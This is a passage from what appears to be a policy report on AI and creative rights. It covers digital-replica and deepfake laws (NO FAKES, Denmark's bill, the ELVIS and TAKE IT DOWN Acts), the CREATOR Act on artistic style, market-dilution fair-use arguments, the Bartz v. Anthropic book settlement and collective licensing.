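| Transfer during life | No assignment | Also no transfer through bankruptcy, debt collection or a court order |
| Signing an adult's licence | The person or a representative | Only the person |
| Renewal after death | Requires authorised public use | A film or recording on sale now counts as use |
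| People who died at least ten years ago | No special registration | Heirs get a 90-day window |
| Coincidental resemblance | No special limit | No liability unless the person is publicly known and the likeness has commercial value |

The first two changes help living people and match concerns Rothman had raised about creditors and managers. The next two help estates and the companies that buy from them. The last protects a film-maker whose invented character happens to look like a stranger. This seems sensible, though it gives a celebrity more protection than a private person in the same position. The committee left the notary and the rest of the counter-notice procedure almost unchanged.

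Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* records that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns at the meeting, while Alex Padilla mentioned the burden on platforms. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 24 June. On 30 September its other lead sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he worried about satire such as The Onion's and the AI-generated images President Trump shares. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

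### Denmark's way of removing fakes

In June 2025 nine Danish parties agreed to add two protections to the country's copyright law. One would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's personal characteristics, such as their face or voice, without consent. The other would protect performers against imitations of their performances. The Danish Ministry of Culture expected performers to suffer badly because almost anyone could now copy their voice and appearance. The draft that Denmark sent to the European Commission also covered foreigners, so an American could use the law if a fake of them circulated in Denmark.

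The Danish bill has moved more slowly than planned. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), expected the law to take effect in July 2026, but it was still a draft when IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) appeared in June. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). In early December the lawyer Olson (2026) was already calling it a law in the headline *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*, but that does not prove that parliament has voted. The bill will probably pass, since so many parties support it.

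The Danish plan relies on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how platforms must handle illegal content. Anyone can report such content, but the report has to explain why it is illegal, which is difficult when a fake is cruel but breaks no specific law. The Danish bill would give victims a rule to cite. As Stones Law explains, sharing a fake would not be a crime, and the plan creates no special right to compensation. Victims could still seek damages under ordinary civil law, and Danish and EU authorities could fine platforms that fail to remove illegal fakes.

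The pupil would get roughly the same help in Denmark as under NO FAKES, at the same negligible cost. She would lose little by not having the fixed award of $5,000, which would seldom justify a lawsuit. The parody maker would be much better off in Denmark. The DSA requires all but small platforms to give reasons for a removal and to hear an appeal free of charge, and the maker would not need a notary or have to consent to be sued. Danish platforms would still have some reason to remove too much, because the fines are for leaving illegal material up.

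The bill allows satire, parody and political criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe's own experience shows that this exception may be hard to apply. Somebody turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she told reporters that she found it deeply intrusive even if it carried a satire label. She wants the courts to decide what counts as satire, but platforms will have to decide first, usually without a judge.

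Denmark could have triggered the same removal procedure with a rule in privacy law rather than copyright law, because the DSA applies to whatever EU or national law makes illegal. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) critically examines Denmark's choice of copyright. The choice matters in practice because people routinely sell copyrights, while personality rights are usually harder to give up. If Danish courts let companies buy consent in advance for every possible use, people in Denmark could also end up signing the protection away in standard contracts.

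### Other ways to control replicas

Tennessee, home of the country music industry, passed its ELVIS Act in 2024. The Act extended the state's right of publicity to voices, including simulated ones, and made suppliers liable for tools whose main purpose is to copy a person without permission. Like NO FAKES, it lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. But Tennessee lets people assign the right as well as license it, so a session singer there gains a claim against voice cloners but can also sign the right away in a contract. NO FAKES would leave the ELVIS Act in force because the Tennessee law predates 2025.

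Unions can bargain over terms that neither law provides. In 2023, after a long strike, SAG-AFTRA won an agreement that requires film and television studios to get an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica. The studio has to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, much as NO FAKES would later require. If it uses the replica in scenes the actor would otherwise have performed, it generally has to pay for the days of work replaced. NO FAKES would let actors ask for payment but wouldn't guarantee it.

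The bill exempts licences under a union agreement that "addresses digital replicas" from its limits on how long a licence can last, its signature rules and its special protections for children. The exemption makes sense where a union has negotiated better terms, but it sets no minimum standard, so a weak agreement that mentions replicas could leave union members without protections that a non-union actor would keep. Freelancers who record voice-overs through a website have no such agreement and would depend on the statute.

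The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims a removal procedure without creating a property right. Arguing for the bill in September 2024, Cruz told the Senate about a high school pupil who had used AI to make fake nude images of a classmate. The victim's parents reported the images to the social media company without success, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024). Senator Cory Booker blocked the bill that day, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, with the same kind of objection that Cruz later used against NO FAKES. The bill became law in 2025.

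The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can act against those that don't. The Act gives victims no right that could be licensed to a company or inherited, but they don't have to pay for a lawsuit to make the platform act.

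The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not help the girl in the fake confession, because that video is not intimate. Congress could extend the removal duty to other harmful fakes without making anyone's face property. It would then need to give parody makers a cheap way to appeal, which the Act does not require. Voice actors would still need a separate right to consent and payment, since removing a clone does not pay them for the work it has already replaced.

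## Proposals to protect artistic style

NO FAKES and the Danish bill protect a voice or a face, which identifies one person. Illustrators and painters instead complain that anyone can type an artist's name into an image generator and get new pictures that look like that artist's work. The pictures don't have to copy any particular work or show the artist's face, so copyright and the likeness bills may not help.

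### A copied painting and a painting in the same manner

Suppose a painter specialises in harbours at night, in flat blocks of dark blue with a single lit window. A poster company that photographs one of her paintings and sells prints infringes her copyright. It would probably still infringe if it moved a boat and changed the colour of the window, because she only has to show that the company copied her work and that the result is "substantially similar". If another painter studies all her harbours and then paints a railway station in flat dark blue with one lit window, that painter owes her nothing, because they borrowed her whole style without copying a picture.

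The same generally applies if an AI program makes the picture of the railway station, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). Whether the developer could lawfully copy the harbour pictures to train the program is a separate question.

The boundary is less clear than this pair suggests. Some courts ask whether two works share a "total concept and feel", and feel is hard to separate from style. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that courts sometimes protect part of what people call style. But the station has so little in common with any one harbour that the first painter would almost certainly lose.

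### What artists and Adobe asked for

Many artists asked the U.S. Copyright Office to protect artistic style. The Office's 2024 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1 Digital Replicas*, quotes one who said that the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation. The Authors Guild complained that somebody had used AI to write the last two novels in George R. R. Martin's unfinished fantasy series. Artists have always had human imitators, but commenters argued that the time and labour needed to imitate an artist used to limit the damage.

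Adobe makes Photoshop and its own AI image generator. In July 2023, its general counsel, Dana Rao, asked Congress for a "federal anti-impersonation right" against people who intentionally imitate an artist's style or likeness, according to Fox Business' *Adobe tells Congress to give artists the right to block AI*. Adobe later called the proposal the FAIR Act and limited it to imitation with AI tools for commercial gain.

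The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the harm was serious but advised against including style in a federal law on digital replicas. It said a style usually can't be defined apart from particular works, so the limits of a right would be hard to set. Google and the EFF had warned that later artists need to build on earlier styles. The Office also pointed to existing laws against passing off one's goods as someone else's and against deceiving consumers, and said it might reconsider if these proved inadequate.

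Those laws work best when a buyer has been deceived. A living painter may lose a sale to a print honestly labelled "AI image in the style of" that painter, even if no buyer is deceived.

### The CREATOR Act

The *CREATOR Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 June 2026, would give visual artists an exclusive right over "stylistic impersonation" by AI. The term covers still images made by a system that someone deliberately prompted or set up to emulate visual characteristics the public associates with the artist. The image must also combine those characteristics in a way that is likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

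Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) describes the bill's target as someone who uses AI "to fake an artist's identity". The bill goes further, because an honestly labelled imitation could also break the law if it took sales from the artist. This closes the gap in the existing laws but also brings the bill closer to granting ownership of a style.

Imitation by hand would remain lawful, which matters because young artists learn by imitating older ones. But a website often can't tell from a picture whether AI made it. The bill protects sites that promptly remove material after a complaint, so a student's hand-painted station could disappear from an online shop. The student would be better protected than the parody maker under NO FAKES. A counter-notice doesn't have to be notarized, and anyone who knowingly sends a false complaint owes the student's legal fees and at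 least $5,000, plus any actual losses.

The bill is much weaker on contracts. It would let an artist assign the right permanently, which NO FAKES would not allow. The Copyright Office recommended banning the assignment of replica rights because people may sign bad deals early in their careers, as illustrators also do. A publisher could demand the right in its contracts, as the EFF expects studios and record labels to do under NO FAKES. The publisher could then license an AI company to produce new pictures in the illustrator's style. The illustrator could still draw by hand, but might need the publisher's permission to sell AI-assisted pictures in that style.

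Employers would not automatically own their employees' styles, because the bill defines an artist as a human individual and has no equivalent of the copyright rule that treats the employer as the author. But a clause in the employment contract would be enough to transfer the right. Possibly nobody would hold a right in a house style that the public associates with a company and not with any one artist. Studio Ghibli's style may be an example. The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* recalls the huge number of images that people made in the Japanese animation company's style with OpenAI's image generator in 2025.

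Heirs could keep the right for up to 50 years after the artist's death. After the first ten years, they would have to renew it every five years, but unlike heirs under NO FAKES, they would not have to show that they had used it.

A winning artist could claim between $10,000 and $100,000 for each image, or between $50,000 and $150,000 if the violation was wilful. The bill does not make the loser pay the artist's legal fees. If a lawsuit costs $50,000, the hypothetical figure used earlier, an artist who expects the minimum of $10,000 would lose money by suing over one image. With ten images on sale, the minimum rises to $100,000, and suing is worthwhile if the chance of winning exceeds 50 percent and the seller can pay. The right would be most useful against shops that sell imitations in bulk.

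Artists would also have to prove that the public associates the style with them. The bill does not create a register of living artists' styles. Its lead sponsor, Beth Van Duyne, told Axios (*Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*, 2026) that an ordinary observer could easily recognise an imitation. That may be true for a celebrated illustrator, but one with a few regular clients and an equally distinctive style could fail the test because too few people know the work.

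AI developers would face little risk under the bill. The provider of a general-purpose system would be liable only if it had both configured the system to imitate a specific artist and expressly marketed it for that. Nobody could sue under the bill over training alone. Under another clause, a system's ability to produce lookalikes is not evidence that it trained on the artist's work. That clause is not expressly limited to lawsuits under the bill, so developers might cite it against artists in copyright cases, although the bill by its own terms does not limit copyright. Van Duyne told Axios that technology platforms largely supported the bill because one federal rule is easier to follow than many state laws. Like NO FAKES, the bill will lapse in early January unless both houses pass it.

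### Who sued and who paid in music

In some disputes over songs, copyright has come close to protecting style. "Blurred Lines", a 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, had a similar feel to Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" from 1977. Thicke and Williams sued first, asking for a ruling that they had copied nothing, and Gaye's children countersued. In 2015 a jury awarded the children about $7.4 million. The judge reduced this to $5.3 million but also gave them half of the song's future songwriting income.

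An appeals court upheld the core of the verdict in 2018 by two votes to one. The majority denied that its decision protected a style or a groove, but the dissenting judge, Jacqueline Nguyen, thought it did. Thicke, Williams and Williams's publishing company had to pay Marvin Gaye's heirs, while their record label was not held liable.

Other musicians shared songwriting credits without a trial. Soon after the verdict, the writers of an old Gap Band song received credits on Mark Ronson's "Uptown Funk" and a reported 17 percent of the song. In 2021 Olivia Rodrigo shared the credit for "Good 4 U" with two writers from the band Paramore. The verdict gave songwriters a reason to fear juries, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they had settled such claims before 2015.

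Ed Sheeran settled a claim over "Photograph" in 2017 but fought later ones. In 2022 the High Court in London found that "Shape of You" did not copy a song by Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue, two little-known songwriters, who then had to pay more than £900,000 towards the other side's costs. In 2023 a New York jury rejected a claim by heirs of Ed Townsend, who co-wrote "Let's Get It On" with Marvin Gaye, that Sheeran had copied the song in "Thinking Out Loud". An investment company that had bought a share in "Let's Get It On" sued separately, and an appeals court rejected its claim in 2024 because the chords and rhythm were too common for anyone to own.

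Heirs and an investor brought the American claims, and the working musicians who sued in London lost a great deal of money. Sheeran could afford years of litigation to establish that he had done nothing wrong. A songwriter with one modest hit would probably have given up a share of the song. The CREATOR Act would avoid some of these disputes because it covers only AI images that deliberately target an artist. A broader right in style would encourage more of them because claimants would no longer have to identify a copied melody.

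### What illustrators have lost

Illustrators appear to be losing work. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. About 26 percent of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, but data from employers also suggest a decline. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that job posts for creating images on a large freelancing website fell by 17 percent after AI image generators appeared.

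Neither figure separates the work lost to imitations of a particular artist from the work lost to cheap pictures in general. A client who wants a picture of a fox in a raincoat for a birthday card can ask for one without naming an illustrator, and the CREATOR Act would give no one a claim over the result. If most lost commissions are of this kind, a right in style would do little for illustrators' incomes, even if every artist kept the right and could afford to enforce it.

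### A flood of similar works

Copyright owners have another argument that does cover the fox. They say that AI developers copy works to build a machine that floods the market with competing ones, and that this "market dilution" should count against a fair use defence. Courts weigh four factors when they decide whether copying is fair, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the original. Traditionally, courts were concerned mainly with copies that buyers would accept in place of the original. The dilution argument extends this concern to large numbers of new works that copy nothing but compete for the same buyers.

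Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California endorsed the argument in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria thought AI-generated books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie but could prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He also expected a large effect on the market for images. Two days earlier, in a case against Anthropic, another judge had dismissed this kind of harm by comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria rejected the comparison because, unlike teaching children, training a model enables one person to produce countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time.

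The thirteen authors still lost, because they had barely raised the argument and had no evidence for it. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales in the period shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write books that competed with theirs, how many sales they would lose, and how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted books. The last point makes dilution much harder to prove:

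harm that counts = income if the model had not trained on copyrighted works − income with the model as it is.

Suppose an illustrator's income falls from $40,000 to $28,000 after an image generator appears, but would have fallen to $31,000 if the generator had trained only on pictures out of copyright. The illustrator has lost $12,000, but only $3,000 counts as harm from training on copyrighted pictures. That amount would shrink if developers learned to build equally good generators without those pictures. Chhabria expected copyrighted training data to make a large difference for books, since models write better after training on more of them.

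The Copyright Office agreed in a 2025 report that dilution may weigh against fair use. The Office stressed that AI models produce content at "superhuman speed and scale", according to The Decoder's *US Copyright Office says fair use does not cover AI*. Some scholars reject the theory because copyright has never protected authors from lawful competition. The Trump administration believes training is lawful but wants the courts to decide, according to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026). In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

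In mid-November 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the issue as unsettled. A federal appeals court had ruled in September that the company ROSS could not rely on fair use after copying legal summaries to train a search tool. But that tool only quoted existing court opinions, so the ruling has limited relevance to a machine that creates new books or pictures.

If courts accept the market dilution theory, developers will probably have to buy licences, and the money will go first to whoever owns the copyright in the training material, who may be a publisher rather than the illustrator. The theory has an advantage over a right in style because it leaves everyone free to work in any style. It also accounts for the harm to little-known artists, though they are least able to pay an economist to measure it.

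### Protecting the artist's name

A narrower law could ban the use of a living artist's name, without permission, to sell AI images or advertise an AI tool. Trademark law and the right of publicity already cover some of these uses. A specific rule would be easier to enforce because the artist could point to the name in the advertisement, and no court would have to define a style. Congress could also bar artists from assigning this protection to others, as New York does with its right over names, pictures and voices.

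The table compares the approaches for the painter of harbours. It leaves aside whether the AI developer needed permission for training.

| What someone sells | Copyright | CREATOR Act | Rule on artists' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints of one of her harbours | Forbidden | Not covered unless AI made them | Not covered |
| A station painted by hand in her manner | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI station advertised as "in the style of" her | Generally allowed | Forbidden if it misleads buyers or affects her market | Forbidden |
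| An AI station made with her name in the prompt but sold without it | Generally allowed | Forbidden if it misleads buyers or affects her market | Allowed |
| An AI station from a prompt that mentions neither her nor her style | Generally allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule on names would help most with a problem like McKernan's, where imitations appear when clients search for the artist. It would not stop a company from privately generating pictures in an artist's style instead of commissioning the artist.

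Developers can limit the imitation of artists by blocking their names in prompts. OpenAI designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and Microsoft let artists ask it to restrict images associated with their names. Users can get around such blocks by describing the style instead, for example by asking for flat blue shapes and a lit window. A legal ban on names in prompts would have the same weakness, and it would also stop a teacher from using a painter's name to generate examples of the painter's style for a class. The Authors Guild's proposal to charge for names in prompts would let the teacher do this for a fee, but other users could avoid the fee by leaving out the name.

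## The Anthropic book settlement

Writers whose books Anthropic downloaded from pirate websites obtained $1.5 billion under existing copyright law, without needing a new right. It was the largest copyright class action settlement in history. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, filed the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on 19 August 2024. *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page from Lieff Cabraser, one of their law firms, says the complaint accused Anthropic of building its Claude models from large collections of pirated books, including theirs.

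### What the money is for

Anthropic argued that its copying was fair use. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, who compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, agreed in part. He held that Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, and its training of models on those scans, were fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two online collections of pirated books. Alsup refused to accept the fair use defense for those copies before trial, so Anthropic faced a jury trial in December.

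In July Alsup let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned the relevant rights in some of the pirated books. There turned out to be 482,460 such books. If Anthropic had lost, statutory damages would have been about $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per book, and more than $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000. A jury could also have found for Anthropic and awarded nothing. The two sides agreed on terms on 25 August 2025, while Anthropic was still asking an appeals court to overturn the ruling that allowed the class action.

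The settlement therefore compensates for piracy but sets no price for training. Many news reports blur this distinction. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the company used the pirated copies to train Claude. In the settlement agreement, Anthropic states that no commercially released model was trained on files from either collection. At least one author disputed this statement, which was never tested at trial.

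Authors and publishers in the class gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books. They kept any claim over what its models produce and over anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought the same books second-hand could have trained on them without paying the authors.

### Which books counted

Anthropic's pirate collections contained around seven million works, according to *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams and bad deals. The settlement covers about 7 percent of them, although the seven million may include duplicates.

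To qualify, a book needed an ISBN, the book trade's standard identifying number, or Amazon's equivalent. It also needed a copyright registration with the U.S. Copyright Office, made within five years of publication and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

Alsup required registration for practical reasons. Without it, an owner generally can't claim statutory damages, and the court would have had to work out what each book's owner had lost. Courts also presume that a copyright is valid if its owner registered it within five years of publication, so the court didn't have to check the copyright in each of nearly half a million books.

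The registration requirement favours authors with professional publishers. Large American publishers employ people to register their books, and many contracts oblige them to do so. Self-published authors have to find out about registration and pay for it themselves. Foreign publishers have little reason to register in the United States, and eight Italian publishers asked the court to widen the class. The class also excluded journal articles, because they have no ISBN.

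Some authors with professional publishers still missed out because their publisher had never registered the book. Macmillan told authors who asked that "this was largely our mistake and we take full responsibility", and promised to pay them what they would have received. Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had made such a promise. Macmillan will first have to establish which unregistered books Anthropic downloaded, but only one of the two pirate collections is publicly available.

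Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, pointed out that owners of unlisted books gave up nothing and could still sue. But an owner without a timely registration can usually recover only actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copying, which could be too small to justify a federal lawsuit. Alsup once remarked that damages in this case might be as low as "$1 or $5 or $10" a book, because Anthropic could lawfully have bought a used copy for a dollar.

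### What each book earns

The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 July 2026) gave the authors' lawyers $101.56 million. That left about $1.4 billion for the 440,490 books claimed by April, or $3,175 each. In Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, the novelist Courtney Milan calculates that litigation expenses, an $18.2 million reserve for running the settlement and $15,000 for each of the three lead authors reduce the amount per book to $3,127.

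Two later changes roughly cancel out. By the May hearing, owners had claimed 92.77 percent of the listed books, which lowers the payment to about $3,080 a book. But *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the money had earned nearly $25 million in interest by early September. That adds more than $50 a book.

The lawyers had first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower figure would be a windfall. She took the value of their time at their usual hourly rates, $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of earning nothing. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* puts the award at about $2,953 an hour. The decision left the owners of each claimed book about $450 more than the lawyers' first request would have.

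No author would spend $50,000, let alone $27 million, to recover $3,000. The lawyers could take that risk because the potential statutory damages on so many registered books justified it.

Owners receive the money in two instalments. The first is $2,203.56 per book, about 70 percent of the total. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected payment date, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that payments reached authors that week. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) estimates the second at around $930.

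### How authors and publishers divide it

For most books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), from the authors' lawyers, calls this the norm in contracts with trade publishers and university presses. Anyone may claim a different share if their contract supports it. Contracts for educational books vary so much that there is no default, and each claimant must state in good faith what the contract provides.

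The table uses $3,127 per book and ignores interest. The textbook contract is invented.

| Book | Each author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published, or rights returned to the author | $3,127 | $0 |
| Trade book, default split | $1,564 | $1,564 |
| Trade book with two authors, default split | $782 | $1,564 |
| Textbook whose contract gives the author 25 percent | $782 | $2,345 |
| Book that nobody registered | $0 | $0 |

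An author who accepts the default split receives 46 percent of the roughly $3,405 that Anthropic paid for each claimed book. The Authors Guild supported this settlement, although it considers 75 to 85 percent a fair author's share when a publisher licenses a book for AI. These positions are compatible because many publishing contracts already require the author and publisher to split any money from a copyright lawsuit equally.

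If an author and publisher disagree, the settlement's administrator first tries to broker an agreement. If that fails, Theodore Cheng, a neutral lawyer the court appointed as special master, makes a final decision. The contracts he sees remain confidential. A publisher with many disputed titles will gradually learn how Cheng interprets its standard clauses, but an author with one book will not. Disputed books also miss the first round of payments. To get an extra $313, an author who believes the contract promises 60 percent would have to wait, and perhaps argue with a publisher they hope to work with again.

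There seems to be no public total for what authors and publishers each receive. If everyone used the default split, each side would get about $689 million. Authors who own all their rights would raise the authors' total, and textbook contracts would probably lower it. Individual publishers' shares are easier to estimate. The British publisher Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the settlement list. Writer Beware estimated the company's half at about $21 million, assuming it receives $1,500 a title.

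Every book earns the same amount, however well it sells. One author objected that serious books should earn more than "fiction and humor". Equal payment is unusually good for little-known writers. A novelist whose book has been out of print for years may get more from Anthropic than from a decade of royalties. In many earlier cases, such as the lump sums that British publishers paid after 1814, most of the money went to people who were already successful, whereas here the large sums go to whoever owns a lot of registered books.

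### Do publishers deserve half?

Many authors were angry about the publishers' share. Writer Beware quotes one whose publisher had failed to register three of her books and would now collect half the money for the two it did register. Others said publishers had done nothing to earn the money, because three authors brought the lawsuit. Alsup had written the class definition himself and included publishers and estates as well as authors, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

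Lea Bishop, a law professor, made this complaint most thoroughly. She asked the court to decide whether publishers were legally entitled to any of the money. She also alleged that publishers had shaped the distribution plan through an undisclosed arrangement to share fees with the authors' lawyers. The Authors Guild disputed her account. The lawyers replied that a working group of authors' and publishers' representatives had helped design the plan, and that nobody had to accept the default split.

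Publishers have a reasonable legal case for their half. A typical contract gives the publisher the exclusive right to reproduce the book, which is the right Anthropic was accused of infringing. Half is also far more than authors usually get from the sale of a copy. More than 170 publishers also helped by supplying contact details for authors, and an author who never filed a claim can still be paid if the publisher claimed for the book. None of this helps an author whose publisher forgot to register the book, but it does suggest that the equal split follows from contracts that authors signed long before AI training was a consideration.

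Judge Martínez-Olguín did not have to settle the underlying legal question. Bishop had no standing to object because her books were not on the list. The judge approved the plan as fair and responded to complaints about the division mainly by addressing whether Cheng was neutral. The court had reviewed his credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest before appointing him.

### How much support the settlement had

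Owners claimed 91.3 percent of the listed books, compared with around 10 percent of eligible claims in a typical class action, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The rate is good evidence that the search for owners worked. Supporters also treat it as overwhelming approval, but it is weaker evidence of what authors thought, because it counts books, and one claim from either the author or the publisher is enough. On 19 March, eleven days before the deadline, the rate was only 54 percent, and the lawyers still expected claims from some of the largest class members. Publishers claiming thousands of titles at once could account for much of the late rise.

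Only 350 valid requests to leave the class arrived on time, covering 1,802 books. Leaving meant giving up a nearly certain $3,000 for the chance of a larger award. If a lawsuit costs $50,000, the invented figure used earlier, an author who owns all the rights in a book would need a better than 35 percent chance of winning the $150,000 maximum to do better than the settlement. An author awarded $750 would lose money on the lawsuit. About 100 authors and publishers left the class and sued together, which spreads the cost.

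The court received 54 objections and comments and overruled every objection. The main complaints and the judge's answers were as follows.

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| $3,000 is too little when the law allows $150,000 | A jury might have awarded nothing, and a verdict of many billions might not have survived an appeal |
| The class should include unregistered and foreign books | Their owners keep their claims, and registration is what allowed the class to seek statutory damages |
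| Anthropic should have to license books, credit sources or delete its models | The case could not have produced those remedies |
| The official notice steered people towards claiming | The court had reviewed the notice in detail, and it stated the full range of damages |
| The lawyers wanted too much | The judge had already cut their fee |

The first answer is convincing. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that the settlement pays about four times the $750 that courts most often award per work. Authors also gave up less than they would have in an earlier settlement over Google's scanning of library books, which offered far less per book. A judge rejected that settlement in 2011, partly because it would have released claims over future conduct.

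The argument about notice is weaker for people who don't read English. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline to opt out. She said she couldn't understand the notice and had received no Spanish translation, and a stroke then delayed her request. Judge Martínez-Olguín let Esquivel and her nephew, who is also her co-author, opt out late, but refused the same request from a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer who had been sent three notices.

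Three appeals followed in August. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the lawyers' fees, and the third came from a class member who objected to those fees, the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. The first payments went ahead despite the appeals.

### Who could afford to pay

Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments, with the later ones falling due early if it raised enough new money. The last $450 million was not due until September 2027, but Anthropic's $81.3 billion initial public offering in November 2026 made it payable within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The full settlement of $1.5 billion is less than 2 percent of the value of that offering. Several authors had told the court that the settlement was too small to deter AI companies of this size, and they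 may be right about Anthropic.

A small company or a university is in a very different position. The table compares the cost of using pirated books, if the copyright owners sue and win, with the cost of buying and scanning them. The $15 total for a used copy and its scan is an invented figure.

| Number of books | Minimum statutory damages | Settlement's rate | Buying and scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
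| 1,000 | $750,000 | $3.1 million | $15,000 |
| 100,000 | $75 million | $311 million | $1.5 million |
| 482,460 | $362 million | $1.5 billion | $7.2 million |

The minimum statutory damages, $75 million, would bankrupt a start-up that had downloaded 100,000 registered books. The authors would not get that much because, like Lovo's voice actors, they could collect only what the company had. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings would probably not take the case. Universities have some protection, since courts must waive statutory damages for non-profit educational institutions that reasonably believed their copying was fair use. But after Alsup's ruling, it would be hard to reasonably believe that about copying files from a pirate website.

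Under the ruling, developers could still lawfully buy and scan books, at a cost that a well-funded university or a modest company could bear. So the case did not reserve training on books for the richest developers. It made pirating books much more expensive than buying them. Authors receive a royalty if the developer buys new copies and nothing if it buys used ones. Some developers also pay for voluntary licences, but Alsup's ruling gives them less reason to do so.

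That alternative rests on one trial judge's decision, which other judges need not follow. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the decision, and Chhabria has already rejected part of Alsup's reasoning in the Meta case. If higher courts accept that large numbers of machine-written books count against fair use, owning a copy of a book may no longer be enough to train on it legally. Small developers would then also need permission for each book, at whatever price the copyright owner sets.

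## Collective licensing: who is paid when a society licenses everyone's work

A start-up that needed permission for 100,000 books could not negotiate with every owner. A collecting society, which licenses many owners' rights together and divides the income among them, could sell it a single licence. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) gives the example of a radio station that plays hundreds of songs a day, each of which may involve several songwriters, performers, publishers and labels. The Center sells collective licences itself, but arithmetic supports its case for them. If 50 developers each want works from 1,000 owners, they need 50,000 separate agreements, or 1,050 if everyone deals with one society.

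Small owners gain most from collective licensing. Suppose a developer would pay an illustrator €20 to use her pictures, but a contract would cost €100 to negotiate. They make no deal, although both would like one. A society with a standard contract can add her pictures to its catalogue for very little. Small buyers also benefit, because they can't afford a department to negotiate licences.

The law can give a society more or less power over owners who have never joined it.

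| Type of licence | Whose works it covers | Who sets the price | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Owners who have joined | The society and the user | Yes, by not joining |
| Extended | All works of a certain kind | The society and the user, under government supervision | Yes, by opting out |
| Compulsory | All works of a certain kind | The government | No |

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a society usually has to show that it already represents a substantial number of the owners before it can offer an extended licence. Large owners tend to dislike compulsory licences. The *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) from News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, calls them "generally disfavored". Major record labels, unlike unknown poets, can probably negotiate more than a government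 tariff would pay them.

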